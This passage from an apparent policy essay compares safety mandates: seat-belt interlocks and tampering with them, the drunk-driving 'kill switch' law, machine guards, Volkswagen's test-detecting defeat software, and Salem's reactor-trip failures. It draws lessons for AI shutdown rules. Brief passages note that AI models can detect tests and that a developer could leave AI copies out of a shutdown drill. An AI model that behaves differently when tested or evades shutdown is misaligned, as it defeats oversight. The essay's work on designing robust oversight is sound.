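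The interlock raised belt use at first. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter interlock*, had observers look into cars and record whether drivers wore belts. The Transportation Research Board describes 138 observation sites in and around six cities, including Baltimore, Houston and Los Angeles. In 1974 models, which had the interlock, 59% of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. The buzzer seemed to have almost no effect. Among 1972 models, belt use was 25% in cars with a buzzer and 23% in cars without one.

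The interlock was probably not the only reason shoulder-belt use jumped from 7% to 48%, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt, with the shoulder strap permanently attached to the lap strap. But many drivers clearly changed their behaviour. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 1,284 drivers who had seldom or never worn a belt in an older car, and 52% said they wore one in their 1974 model.

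The effect then weakened. In a follow-up report, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, Westefeld and Phillips (1976) tracked belt use on the streets of 19 American cities over 17 months. In February 1974, 76% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 models wore at least a lap belt. By June 1975, only 43% did. Belt use in 1973 models fell from 27% to 20% over the same period, so the interlock cars' lead shrank from 49 percentage points to 23.

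Some of this decline came from tampering. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by telephone. A third said somebody had disabled their interlock, and another 13% said they left it connected but fooled it at least some of the time. The interlock had been disabled in 30% of cars owned for up to six months and 40% of those owned for 15 to 18 months. Disabling was also more common among people who drove the most, who had the most to gain from wearing a belt.

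A further 23% had not disabled the interlock but said they would like to. When asked why they had not, 89% of these drivers said they had never got around to it, and 2% mentioned that it might be illegal. Manufacturers installed working interlocks, as the federal standard required, but the standard gave owners no reason to leave them connected.

The drivers' complaints were mostly practical. They found the belt uncomfortable or inconvenient, or thought it pointless on short trips. Some wanted to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway without buckling up. About one driver in five reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and about half of those faults had not been repaired. Among drivers with no complaints about comfort, 75% said they wore a belt, compared with 35% of those with the most complaints.

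### Congress bans the requirement

According to Time's 1974 news report *SAFETY*, the volume and vehemence of voters' letters to Congress so impressed House members that they voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. The ban on the requirement became law on October 27, 1974, as section 109 of Public Law 93-492, a little over 14 months after the interlock became compulsory.

Besides repealing the rule, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring any seat-belt interlock, or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. From February 1975, NHTSA required a light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that duration. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

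The backlash against interlocks also restricted milder devices for a quarter of a century, because the ban stopped NHTSA from requiring better reminders. When a petitioner asked for them in 1998, the agency replied that it had no authority to require an audible warning longer than eight seconds.

Because the rules changed during the 1975 model year, researchers could compare several designs. Earlier cars had the interlock, and later ones had only the brief reminder. For a short period in between, manufacturers disconnected the interlock but kept the rest of the system, a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up after sitting down. Westefeld and Phillips surveyed owners of cars with each of these designs, and for a smaller group they could also check the answers against what observers had seen on the street.

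| System when the car was delivered | Said they wore a belt | Seen wearing a belt (smaller group) | Said the system had been disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| No warning system | 24% | 31% | Not applicable |

The continuous buzzer did better than the interlock while leaving the driver free to start the car. It was annoying enough to get most people to buckle up, but fewer people disabled it than disabled the interlock. Almost nobody tampered with the brief reminder because there was so little to disable. Cars were not assigned to owners at random, and owners of interlock cars had had about a month longer to disable the system. Even so, the gap between 65% and 50% is large, and it suggests that NHTSA could have achieved more with the buzzer, which Congress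 banned along with the interlock.

Some of the interlock's benefit outlasted the mandate. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, a later NHTSA survey found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models. People normally wear belts more often in newer cars. The survey attributed the reversal to the interlock, although many owners had disconnected it by then.

### The "kill switch" for drunk drivers

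In November 2021, Congress returned to the idea of a car that can stop someone from driving it. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directed the Department of Transportation to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. Opponents call this a kill switch. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit of 0.08, about 30% of all U.S. traffic deaths.

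The act allows a system that measures the driver's blood alcohol, judges impairment from how the person drives, or does both. The system must work accurately and "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, so a breathalyser that the driver has to blow into would not qualify.

NHTSA had to issue a final rule within three years, by November 15, 2024. The act allowed up to three more years if a standard could not meet the ordinary legal tests for car safety rules, provided that the agency explained the delay to Congress every year. In January 2024 NHTSA asked the public for information and received more than 3,000 comments. In its February 2026 report, the agency said it was still committed to a rule but gave no date. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate, reported that the agency had not formally proposed a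 rule by late October.

NHTSA's main reason for the delay is accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and the agency warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, either stopping sober drivers or letting drunk ones go. It did not show its calculation, and 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million, which is well above its figure. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. If the system checked every trip and was wrong once in a thousand, it would stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. The agency knew of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9% accurate.

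NHTSA also has no way to test compliance yet. A federal car standard needs an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether its car will pass. The agency has built a prototype that simulates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a passive alcohol sensor to try it on. Regulators must also decide what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving. NHTSA notes that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. The 1974 interlock avoided this problem because it acted only before the engine started.

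Opponents have tried to end the mandate before it produces a rule. In January 2026 the House rejected, by 164 votes to 268, an amendment to deny money for section 24220, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). But in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transportation funding bill that would block work on the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the mandate, objected that the provision would leave the Transportation Secretary with only an option to study the technology. MADD (2026) cited an IIHS estimate that the mandate would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. In July, Representative Scott Perry promoted a separate bill to repeal the mandate, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost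 (McGreevy, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, 2026).

The act describes a system that detects impairment and responds, and it does not let officials control cars remotely. Part of the opposition rests on social media posts claiming that the government will be able to turn off anybody's car from 2027. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject that claim. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the law does not authorise anybody to collect or share driver data, and that MADD rejects any technology that gives the government access. The fear that sober people will be stranded is much better founded, since NHTSA shares it.

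NHTSA is late with most of the rules that Congress orders, so politics alone does not explain the missed deadline. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The backlash still matters because each year of delay gives opponents another budget in which to cancel the rule. Section 24220 has attracted opposition similar to the interlock's before anybody has driven a car that complies with it, whereas the interlock's opponents mobilised after living with the device.

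### Guards on factory machines

A machine guard is a barrier between a worker and something that cuts, crushes or burns. A guard that workers need to open often usually has an interlock that stops the machine when the guard opens and prevents a restart until it closes. Defeating the interlock lets the machine run with the guard open.

The best-known evidence on how often workers defeat protective devices on machines comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a 2006 study published by the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's accident insurers for industry. Its most often quoted figure is that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, an estimate based on questionnaires rather than machine inspections. This is close to the 33% of American drivers who reported a disabled interlock, although the two surveys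 measured different things.

The reasons were also similar. Protective devices slowed the work down, blocked the view or made a job awkward. Designers had often planned for normal production and neglected other tasks, such as setting up the machine for a new part, finding a fault or clearing a jam. If the machine runs only with the guard closed, a worker who has to do one of these tasks may have to choose between defeating the guard and leaving the task undone.

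European law makes manufacturers partly responsible for this. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, guards must not be easy to bypass. They must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and, where possible, let people change tools and do maintenance without removing the guard or disabling the device. The law therefore treats a guard's inconvenience, which tempts people to bypass it, as a design fault.

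Since 2013, ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks on machine guards, has included a method for assessing the incentive to defeat an interlock. The designer lists every operating mode of the machine and every task people will perform on it, from installation to cleaning. For each task, the designer asks whether a worker can do it in one of those modes without defeating the interlock, and what the worker would gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view, less physical effort or fewer interruptions. If the incentive is substantial, the designer should change the machine or add a suitable operating mode. If some incentive remains after that, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat, for example by placing the switch out of reach or having the control system check that the interlock's signals make sense.

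Suppose a company is designing a milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating cutter behind an interlocked door. Metal chips collect around the cutter, and the operator has to clear them 30 times a shift. Each time, the operator loses 40 seconds waiting for the cutter to stop and then restarting the machine. The assessment might look like this:

| Task | Possible without defeating the interlock? | What the worker would gain by defeating it | Incentive |
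|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a batch of parts | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Clearing chips | Yes, but with a stop each time | 20 minutes a shift | High |
| Watching the first cut on a new part | Only through a dirty window | A clear view | High |
| Adjusting a moving part at close range | No | The ability to do the job at all | Very high |

A tougher switch would leave all of these incentives in place. Jets of coolant that wash the chips away might reduce the openings from 30 a shift to three, and the lost time from 20 minutes to two. A better window or a camera would let the operator watch the first cut. For the close adjustment, the designer could add a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the door open, and only while the operator holds down a control. After these changes, the operator would have little reason to defeat the interlock, and the designer could concentrate on whatever incentive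 remains.

NHTSA took these steps in the opposite order in 1973. Its logic circuit was a more sophisticated way to catch people who had fooled the buzzer, but many of them still found the belts uncomfortable, and now they could not move the car ten feet without buckling up. The German survey predates the 2013 method, so it cannot show whether better design has reduced tampering.

### Who bears the burden

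The interlock required drivers to buckle up every time before starting the car. Most people who wear a seat belt fasten it after they start the engine, so the interlock inconvenienced careful drivers as well as careless ones. A newer design blocks only the gearshift, so a driver can start the engine before buckling up. IIHS tested it on 32 volunteers who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt and admitted they did not always buckle up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the institute concluded that interlocks could raise belt use if reintroduced.

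Most shutdown capabilities for AI models would be far less intrusive than these devices. A way to take a hosted model offline in an emergency does nothing in normal use, so customers would have little reason to resent it. The developer would notice it more, because it has to pay for it. Customers would have more reason to object if the law also led companies to suspend accounts automatically for suspicious behaviour. If a service handled a billion requests a day and its monitor wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would block a million legitimate requests a day. The company could loosen the monitor to block fewer legitimate users, but it would then miss more real misuse, a tradeoff NHTSA also faced.

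A mandate lasts longer when its burden falls mainly on the people who cause the problem. NHTSA considers alcohol interlocks effective when courts or states impose them on people convicted of drunk driving. These devices require a breath test, which is much more intrusive than anything section 24220 would allow, but they affect only that small group of drivers. Seat-belt laws similarly fine only people who do not wear a belt. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and by 1992 the car industry had lobbied 42 states into having one. According to the Transportation Research Board, observed belt use rose from 14% to 62% over those years.

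In a factory, the worker who defeats a guard takes the physical risk, while the employer gets much of the extra output. If nobody can meet a production target with the guard closed, the employer who set the target has in effect asked workers to open the guard, and punishing a worker for doing so leaves the target in place. Some vehicle owners who remove emission controls have a motive similar to the employer's, since they save money or gain engine power while other people breathe the exhaust.

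Belt reminders eventually improved without a mandate. In some of its 2000 models, Ford introduced a reminder that begins about a minute after the driver sets off unbelted. It chimes and flashes for six seconds, pauses for thirty, and repeats this for up to five minutes. A driver who has buckled up never hears it, and the car starts either way. In 2002 the head of NHTSA, which could not require such a device, wrote to the other manufacturers asking them to copy it.

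## Emission controls: cheating the test and removing the equipment

The emission controls on a diesel engine mostly protect people other than the owner, who pays for them in fuel, fluid and repairs, whereas a seat belt protects the person who fastens it. Some manufacturers have responded by programming engines to run cleanly only during the official test, and some owners by buying kits that remove the equipment. American law bans both. Regulators needed outside help to catch Volkswagen, the most notorious of the manufacturers. In January 2026, the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges over the software in the removal kits.

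### What clean exhaust costs

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, explains that tuning a diesel engine for better fuel economy raises its NOx emissions, while changes that reduce NOx tend to produce more soot.

Manufacturers can also clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine. A NOx trap stores the gases until the engine briefly runs on extra fuel to clear the trap. Another system sprays a urea solution, sold as diesel exhaust fluid, into the exhaust from a tank the driver has to refill. A filter catches the soot, which the engine burns off from time to time. All this equipment raises the vehicle's price and eventually needs repair.

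The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut permitted NOx emissions by more than 90% for cars from model year 2007 onwards. It also stopped allowing diesel cars to emit more than petrol cars.

### The ban and the official test

A defeat device is a component or software that makes emission controls work less well in normal use than in the official test. Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer needs an EPA certificate before selling a vehicle, and a vehicle with a defeat device does not qualify for one. The rules let manufacturers weaken the controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage, but they have to tell the EPA.

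In the main test for cars, the vehicle follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The schedule lasts about 31 minutes, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. Other schedules cover fast driving and air conditioning use. The EPA publishes them all so that results are comparable and manufacturers know what a car must do to pass. But a manufacturer that knows the schedule can also program the engine's computer to recognise it.

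The EPA accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using defeat devices as early as 1973. The main emissions test runs with the climate control off, and in 1995 General Motors paid $45 million over 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when it was on.

The largest early case involved truck engines. In October 1998, seven manufacturers that held 95% of the American market for heavy-duty diesel engines settled charges of selling about 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limit during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much NOx on the highway. DieselNet, an industry information service, reported that the engines' computers switched to a more fuel-efficient mode on the highway. A manufacturer that kept its engines clean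 there would presumably have lost customers to rivals whose engines burned less fuel.

The companies denied wrongdoing. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, their executives complained that the agency had known about the software for years. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle emissions, replied that no company had disclosed it and that the agency found out only in 1997. After one company's engine failed a test, EPA staff examined it more rigorously than usual and began measuring trucks on the road. Because the companies settled, no court decided who was right. A vice president at Mack, one of the seven, said the EPA had forced the settlement by threatening to withhold the 1999 certificates that the companies needed to sell their engines.

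The civil penalty of $83.4 million came to about $64 per engine. The companies also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, rebuilds, recalls and testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce NOx. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) recounts that the settlement added tests beyond the standard one and led to American emission standards for truck engines in use. To meet the settlement's terms, the companies hired West Virginia University to propose a portable system for measuring exhaust on the road. Fifteen years later, researchers at the same university used portable equipment to test two Volkswagens on the road.

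### How Volkswagen cheated

Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017) recounts that they could not design one that would both meet the new NOx limit and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software to recognise the published test schedules. When the car's driving matched one of these schedules, the software turned the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it reduced them substantially, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

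Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. The engineers suspected that running in the clean mode put too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that the car started in its dirty mode and switched only after detecting a test. They also had it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since a driver has little reason to steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars as a software update, and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

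By then, outsiders had measured the cars on the road. Scientists at the European Commission had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit on certain routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed in the United States, where limits were stricter. It paid about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

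Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, two of them rented and one borrowed from a private owner. They checked each car for fault codes and found none. Then they drove the cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board over five routes in California: a highway, a winding mountain road, and the city streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also took two of the cars to the state's certification laboratory for the standard test. The report did not name the models, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with the worst emissions as Volkswagens. The third was a BMW.

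| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with a urea system | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW with a urea system | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Normal variation could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since they are usually highest after a cold start. The researchers also drove the Volkswagen with the urea system for nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady highway speed.

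Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The BMW's result on the mountain road shows why this caution was reasonable, because a car can exceed the limit on a difficult route without being programmed to cheat.

Volkswagen exploited that uncertainty. The California Air Resources Board ran its own tests and asked the company increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

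On September 18, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The American total rose to about 590,000 when the case expanded to include larger engines. Volkswagen had reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

The company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and their pollution. Together, these payments come to about $34,000 per car. The total for the truck engines, including the money spent on cleaner technology, was about $800 per engine.

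The 1998 settlement did not deter Volkswagen, whose engineers started work on their engine only eight years later. Yacobucci infers from the BMW's results that the limit was technically achievable. Volkswagen struggled to meet it with a car that would also sell well.

### Why the official tests missed it

Regulators could not have found the software by running more of the same tests. Even if they had put all 482,000 cars on the rollers, every car with a working defeat device would have passed. Manufacturers also had to test cars that had been in use for a while, but they ran those tests in a laboratory on the standard schedules. The EPA tested a few dozen more vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The European system relied more on government testing before sale, and those tests missed the software too.

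The United States had learned part of this lesson in 1998 but applied it only to trucks. Thompson and colleagues pointed out that manufacturers of heavy-duty engines had to meet emission standards on the road, while no equivalent rule existed for cars.

A week after the notice of violation, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), from the convenience store trade association NACS, reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. Volkswagen's 2017 settlement required the company to test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

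Europe was already working on a road test. A European Commission group had considered two ways to make cheating harder: randomizing the driving schedule in the laboratory, and measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of that group. The EU chose road testing, and new car models have had to pass a road test before sale since September 2017. The rule has covered all new cars since September 2019. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, which gave manufacturers time to adapt.

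When a product can detect that it is being tested, a pass shows only how it behaves during tests. The regulator then has to make the test unpredictable or measure the product in ordinary use. This also matters for AI, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

A missing shutdown capability would be harder for outsiders to detect than Volkswagen's cheating. Volkswagen's cars broke the limit during ordinary driving, so anybody with a rented car and the right equipment could measure the excess emissions. A missing shutdown capability would not show up in ordinary use, and outsiders could not test for it in the developer's data centre, so somebody with authority would have to order a drill. A drill that stopped a public service would be harder to fake than an emissions test, because customers would notice if the service kept running. But the developer could still leave some copies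 of the AI out of the drill, such as those used only by its own staff.

### Removal kits for pickup trucks

The law also binds owners, who face the same costs as manufacturers. The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls. It also prohibits making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to defeat the controls, if the person knows or should know the part's purpose.

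The trade in such parts is large. A typical kit includes a straight pipe to replace the filter and catalyst, and a "delete tune", a software file that reprograms the engine. The tune also overrides the onboard diagnostics, which monitor the emission controls, so that the "check engine" light stays off even though the equipment is gone. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, and others do it to get more power or better fuel economy.

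The agency's investigators estimated how many heavier pickups, weighing between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds fully loaded, lost all their emission controls between 2009 and 2019. They collected sales records from 26 companies and counted one truck for each delete tune sold, since sellers generally lock a tune to a single vehicle. The records alone gave 352,109 trucks. Where the investigators had only a distributor's records for a product, they assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of its sales and scaled up the count, which raised the total to 557,478.

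About 37% of the total therefore comes from extrapolation. But the investigators left out twelve product lines for which they had no data, every truck with only some of its controls disabled, and all other kinds of vehicle. EPA stressed that it was describing what its investigations had found, not estimating how common tampering was nationally.

The 557,478 trucks were about 15% of the pickups in this class built with emission controls. The investigators calculated that these trucks would emit 570,000 tons of excess NOx over the rest of their lives, or about a ton each. Adding more than nine million trucks with working controls would produce the same amount. About half of the removals happened by the time the truck was three years old, so old and failing equipment was probably not the main reason.

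The number of tampered trucks is close to the number of Volkswagens sold in the United States with defeat devices. But Drew Kodjak, the ICCT's executive director, called the tampering "far more alarming and widespread" because trucks pollute far more, according to The Drive's *EPA finds rolling coal is making pollution worse in America*.

Federal investigators concentrated on manufacturers and sellers of the kits, repair shops that routinely removed equipment, and commercial fleets. They encouraged the states to deal with individual owners. This was practical because just 28 companies had made the tunes used in the half-million altered trucks. In 2020 a seller faced a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each device, so a company that had sold 10,000 could in theory owe $48 million. In the few years before November 2020, the EPA resolved more than 70 civil cases involving more than a million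 devices. In March 2020 it announced settlements with three companies in Washington state and Idaho whose products had caused at least 49 million pounds of excess emissions (EPA 2020).

Penalizing a company may stop it from selling more kits, but it does not put the filter back on trucks that have already been altered. The EPA's figures suggest that owners in North Dakota had altered about a quarter of these pickups.

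### The federal retreat

Enforcement against the sellers was bipartisan at first. The EPA made it a national priority during Donald Trump's first term, and criminal prosecutions increased in those years, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The Biden administration continued the policy, but Trump reversed it in his second term. In November 2025 he pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks.

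In January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices and to bring no new ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. The EPA's new head of enforcement told staff to stop criminal investigations of tampering with emissions software.

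The Justice Department's legal argument came from Tracy Coiteux, the owner of a car repair business, who had appealed her conviction, arguing that the law does not require anyone to maintain the software in onboard diagnostics. If so, tampering with it can bring only civil penalties. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale. The appeals court had not ruled when Blanche issued his order.

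Tampering remains illegal, and E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* noted that the government may still seek civil penalties. But a seller who no longer risks prison can treat a possible fine as a business expense. The end of criminal prosecutions has also helped companies that courts had already punished. In March 2026 a judge ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. Nobody opposed the request, according to the company's law firm (Sidley, 2026).

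All of this happened without Congress amending the Clean Air Act. An AI shutdown law that depended on one federal department, as H.R. 9917 does, would face the same risk. A later administration could stop inspecting companies or seeking penalties, even though the duty would still be law.

The administration also wants to remove the derate, which cuts engine power in trucks with urea systems if the driver lets the exhaust fluid run out. Like the seat-belt interlock, it makes the vehicle less useful until the driver complies, in this case by keeping the emission controls working. Truckers resent it, partly because a faulty sensor can trigger it when the tank is full. The EPA proposed the change in July 2026 (Wolfe 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*).

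In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), environmental groups argued that without the derate, drivers would have little reason to buy the fluid. A truck running without fluid can emit up to 100 times as much NOx. The groups calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by as much as 38%. The 2% is an assumption made by opponents of the rule, but the EPA's finding about pickups suggests that it is not far-fetched. The groups also complain that the EPA made no estimate itself. The proposal was still under review in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

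## Reactor trips and blowout preventers: emergency shutdown that failed when needed

An emergency shutdown system sits idle until somebody needs it, so ordinary use doesn't expose its faults the way a road test can expose faulty emission controls. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days in February 1983. Operators stopped the reactor by hand and nobody was hurt. In April 2010, the blowout preventer that should have sealed a well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also failed. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

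Nobody had deliberately disabled either system. Both had backup components so that a single fault would not prevent a shutdown, but the backups had faults too.

### How a reactor trip works

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In a pressurised water reactor like Salem's, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the current to the magnets stops, the rods fall into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, ending it within seconds.

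The current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one stops it. Each of Salem's breakers had two devices that could open it. One, the undervoltage attachment, contains a coil that stays energised while the reactor runs. To trip the reactor, the protection system cuts power to the coil, which releases a latch, and a lever then lifts the bar that opens the breaker. A power failure would have the same effect, so this device is fail-closed. The other device, the shunt trip, needs current to open the breaker.

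An automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch in the control room operated both the undervoltage attachment and the shunt trip. The shunt trip opened the breakers, although *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), an account by the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), noted that the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it.

### Two failures in four days

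On February 25, 1983, the water level in a steam generator at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant fell too low during a routine startup. The protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down with the manual switch 25 seconds later, according to the *Licensee Event Report* (1983) that the plant's owner filed with the NRC.

NRC inspectors arrived the next day. Their questions led the company to re-examine a computer printout from February 22, which showed that both breakers had failed to open on an automatic signal that day too. Operators had shut the reactor down by hand, and the company had restarted the plant without anyone noticing that the automatic system had failed. The NRC fined the company $850,000, the agency's largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

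Operators sometimes have little time to react when a reactor fails to trip. In one of the worst cases, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lose their entire water supply. Dircks reported that if the reactor then failed to trip, shutting off the turbine within about a minute and a half would keep the pressure within design limits. But Salem's procedure told operators to trip the reactor by hand only after seeing that its power remained high or that the rods had not gone in. The NRC made the company rewrite the procedure so that operators would act as soon as their instruments showed that the reactor should have tripped.

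The breakers had failed because of friction. Years of use had worn the latches in the undervoltage attachments, and nobody had lubricated them properly. NRC staff also suspected dirt, corrosion and damage from vibration. Salem had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation.

The company already had warnings. A breaker on Salem's other reactor failed a test in August 1982, and another failed during a real trip on January 6, 1983. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 but did not follow the latest recommendations from the manufacturer, Westinghouse. Their work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. Both breakers worked on February 20 and failed two days later.

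Routine tests had not prevented the breaker failures. The company tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment every two months and exercised the shunt trips every week. A breaker that opened in a test could still stick the next time. NRC staff thought wear from frequent operation was the most likely cause of the failures, so the tests may have contributed.

### Why two breakers can fail together

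Suppose a breaker fails once in every 1,000 demands. If two such breakers fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of all failures come from a cause that disables both breakers at once, such as the same neglected lubrication. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both breakers becomes:

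(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The chance that both breakers fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. A third identical breaker would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Similarly, if an AI company installed the same shutdown program in ten data centres, any bug in the program would be present in all ten.

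When Salem's owner proposed testing each undervoltage attachment monthly, the NRC's staff had to decide how much independence to assume between failures. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, calculated how often tests were needed to keep the chance of a failed trip at 3 in 100,000.

| Assumption | Failure data | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| The two breakers fail as a single unit | One double failure in 250 reactor-years | About 6 days |
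| The breakers fail independently | 21 single failures in 220 reactor-years | About 35 days |
| The breakers fail independently | Westinghouse's own data | 2.5 years |

A fault that develops between tests goes undiscovered for half the test interval on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is the yearly failure rate times half the interval. With a failure rate of 1/250 a year, keeping that chance to 0.00003 requires an interval of 2 × 0.00003 × 250, or 0.015 years. With two independent breakers, the chance that both are broken is the square of the failure rate times the square of the interval, divided by three, which allows a much longer interval.

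Houston concluded that the results roughly supported monthly tests but warned that the models might be grossly oversimplified. The 35-day figure leaves out common-cause failures, although Salem had just had one. The manufacturer's data implied a failure rate about 25 times lower than the one the NRC's staff had found in incident reports.

Houston also warned against testing the shunt trips weekly. While one breaker was being tested, its temporary replacement and the other breaker both took their signals from the same half of the protection system, so a single fault there could have blocked an automatic trip.

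### How many tests prove reliability

If a breaker's true failure rate is 0.001, it has a 99.9% chance of passing any one test and a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a tester has to run enough tests that a breaker with a rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

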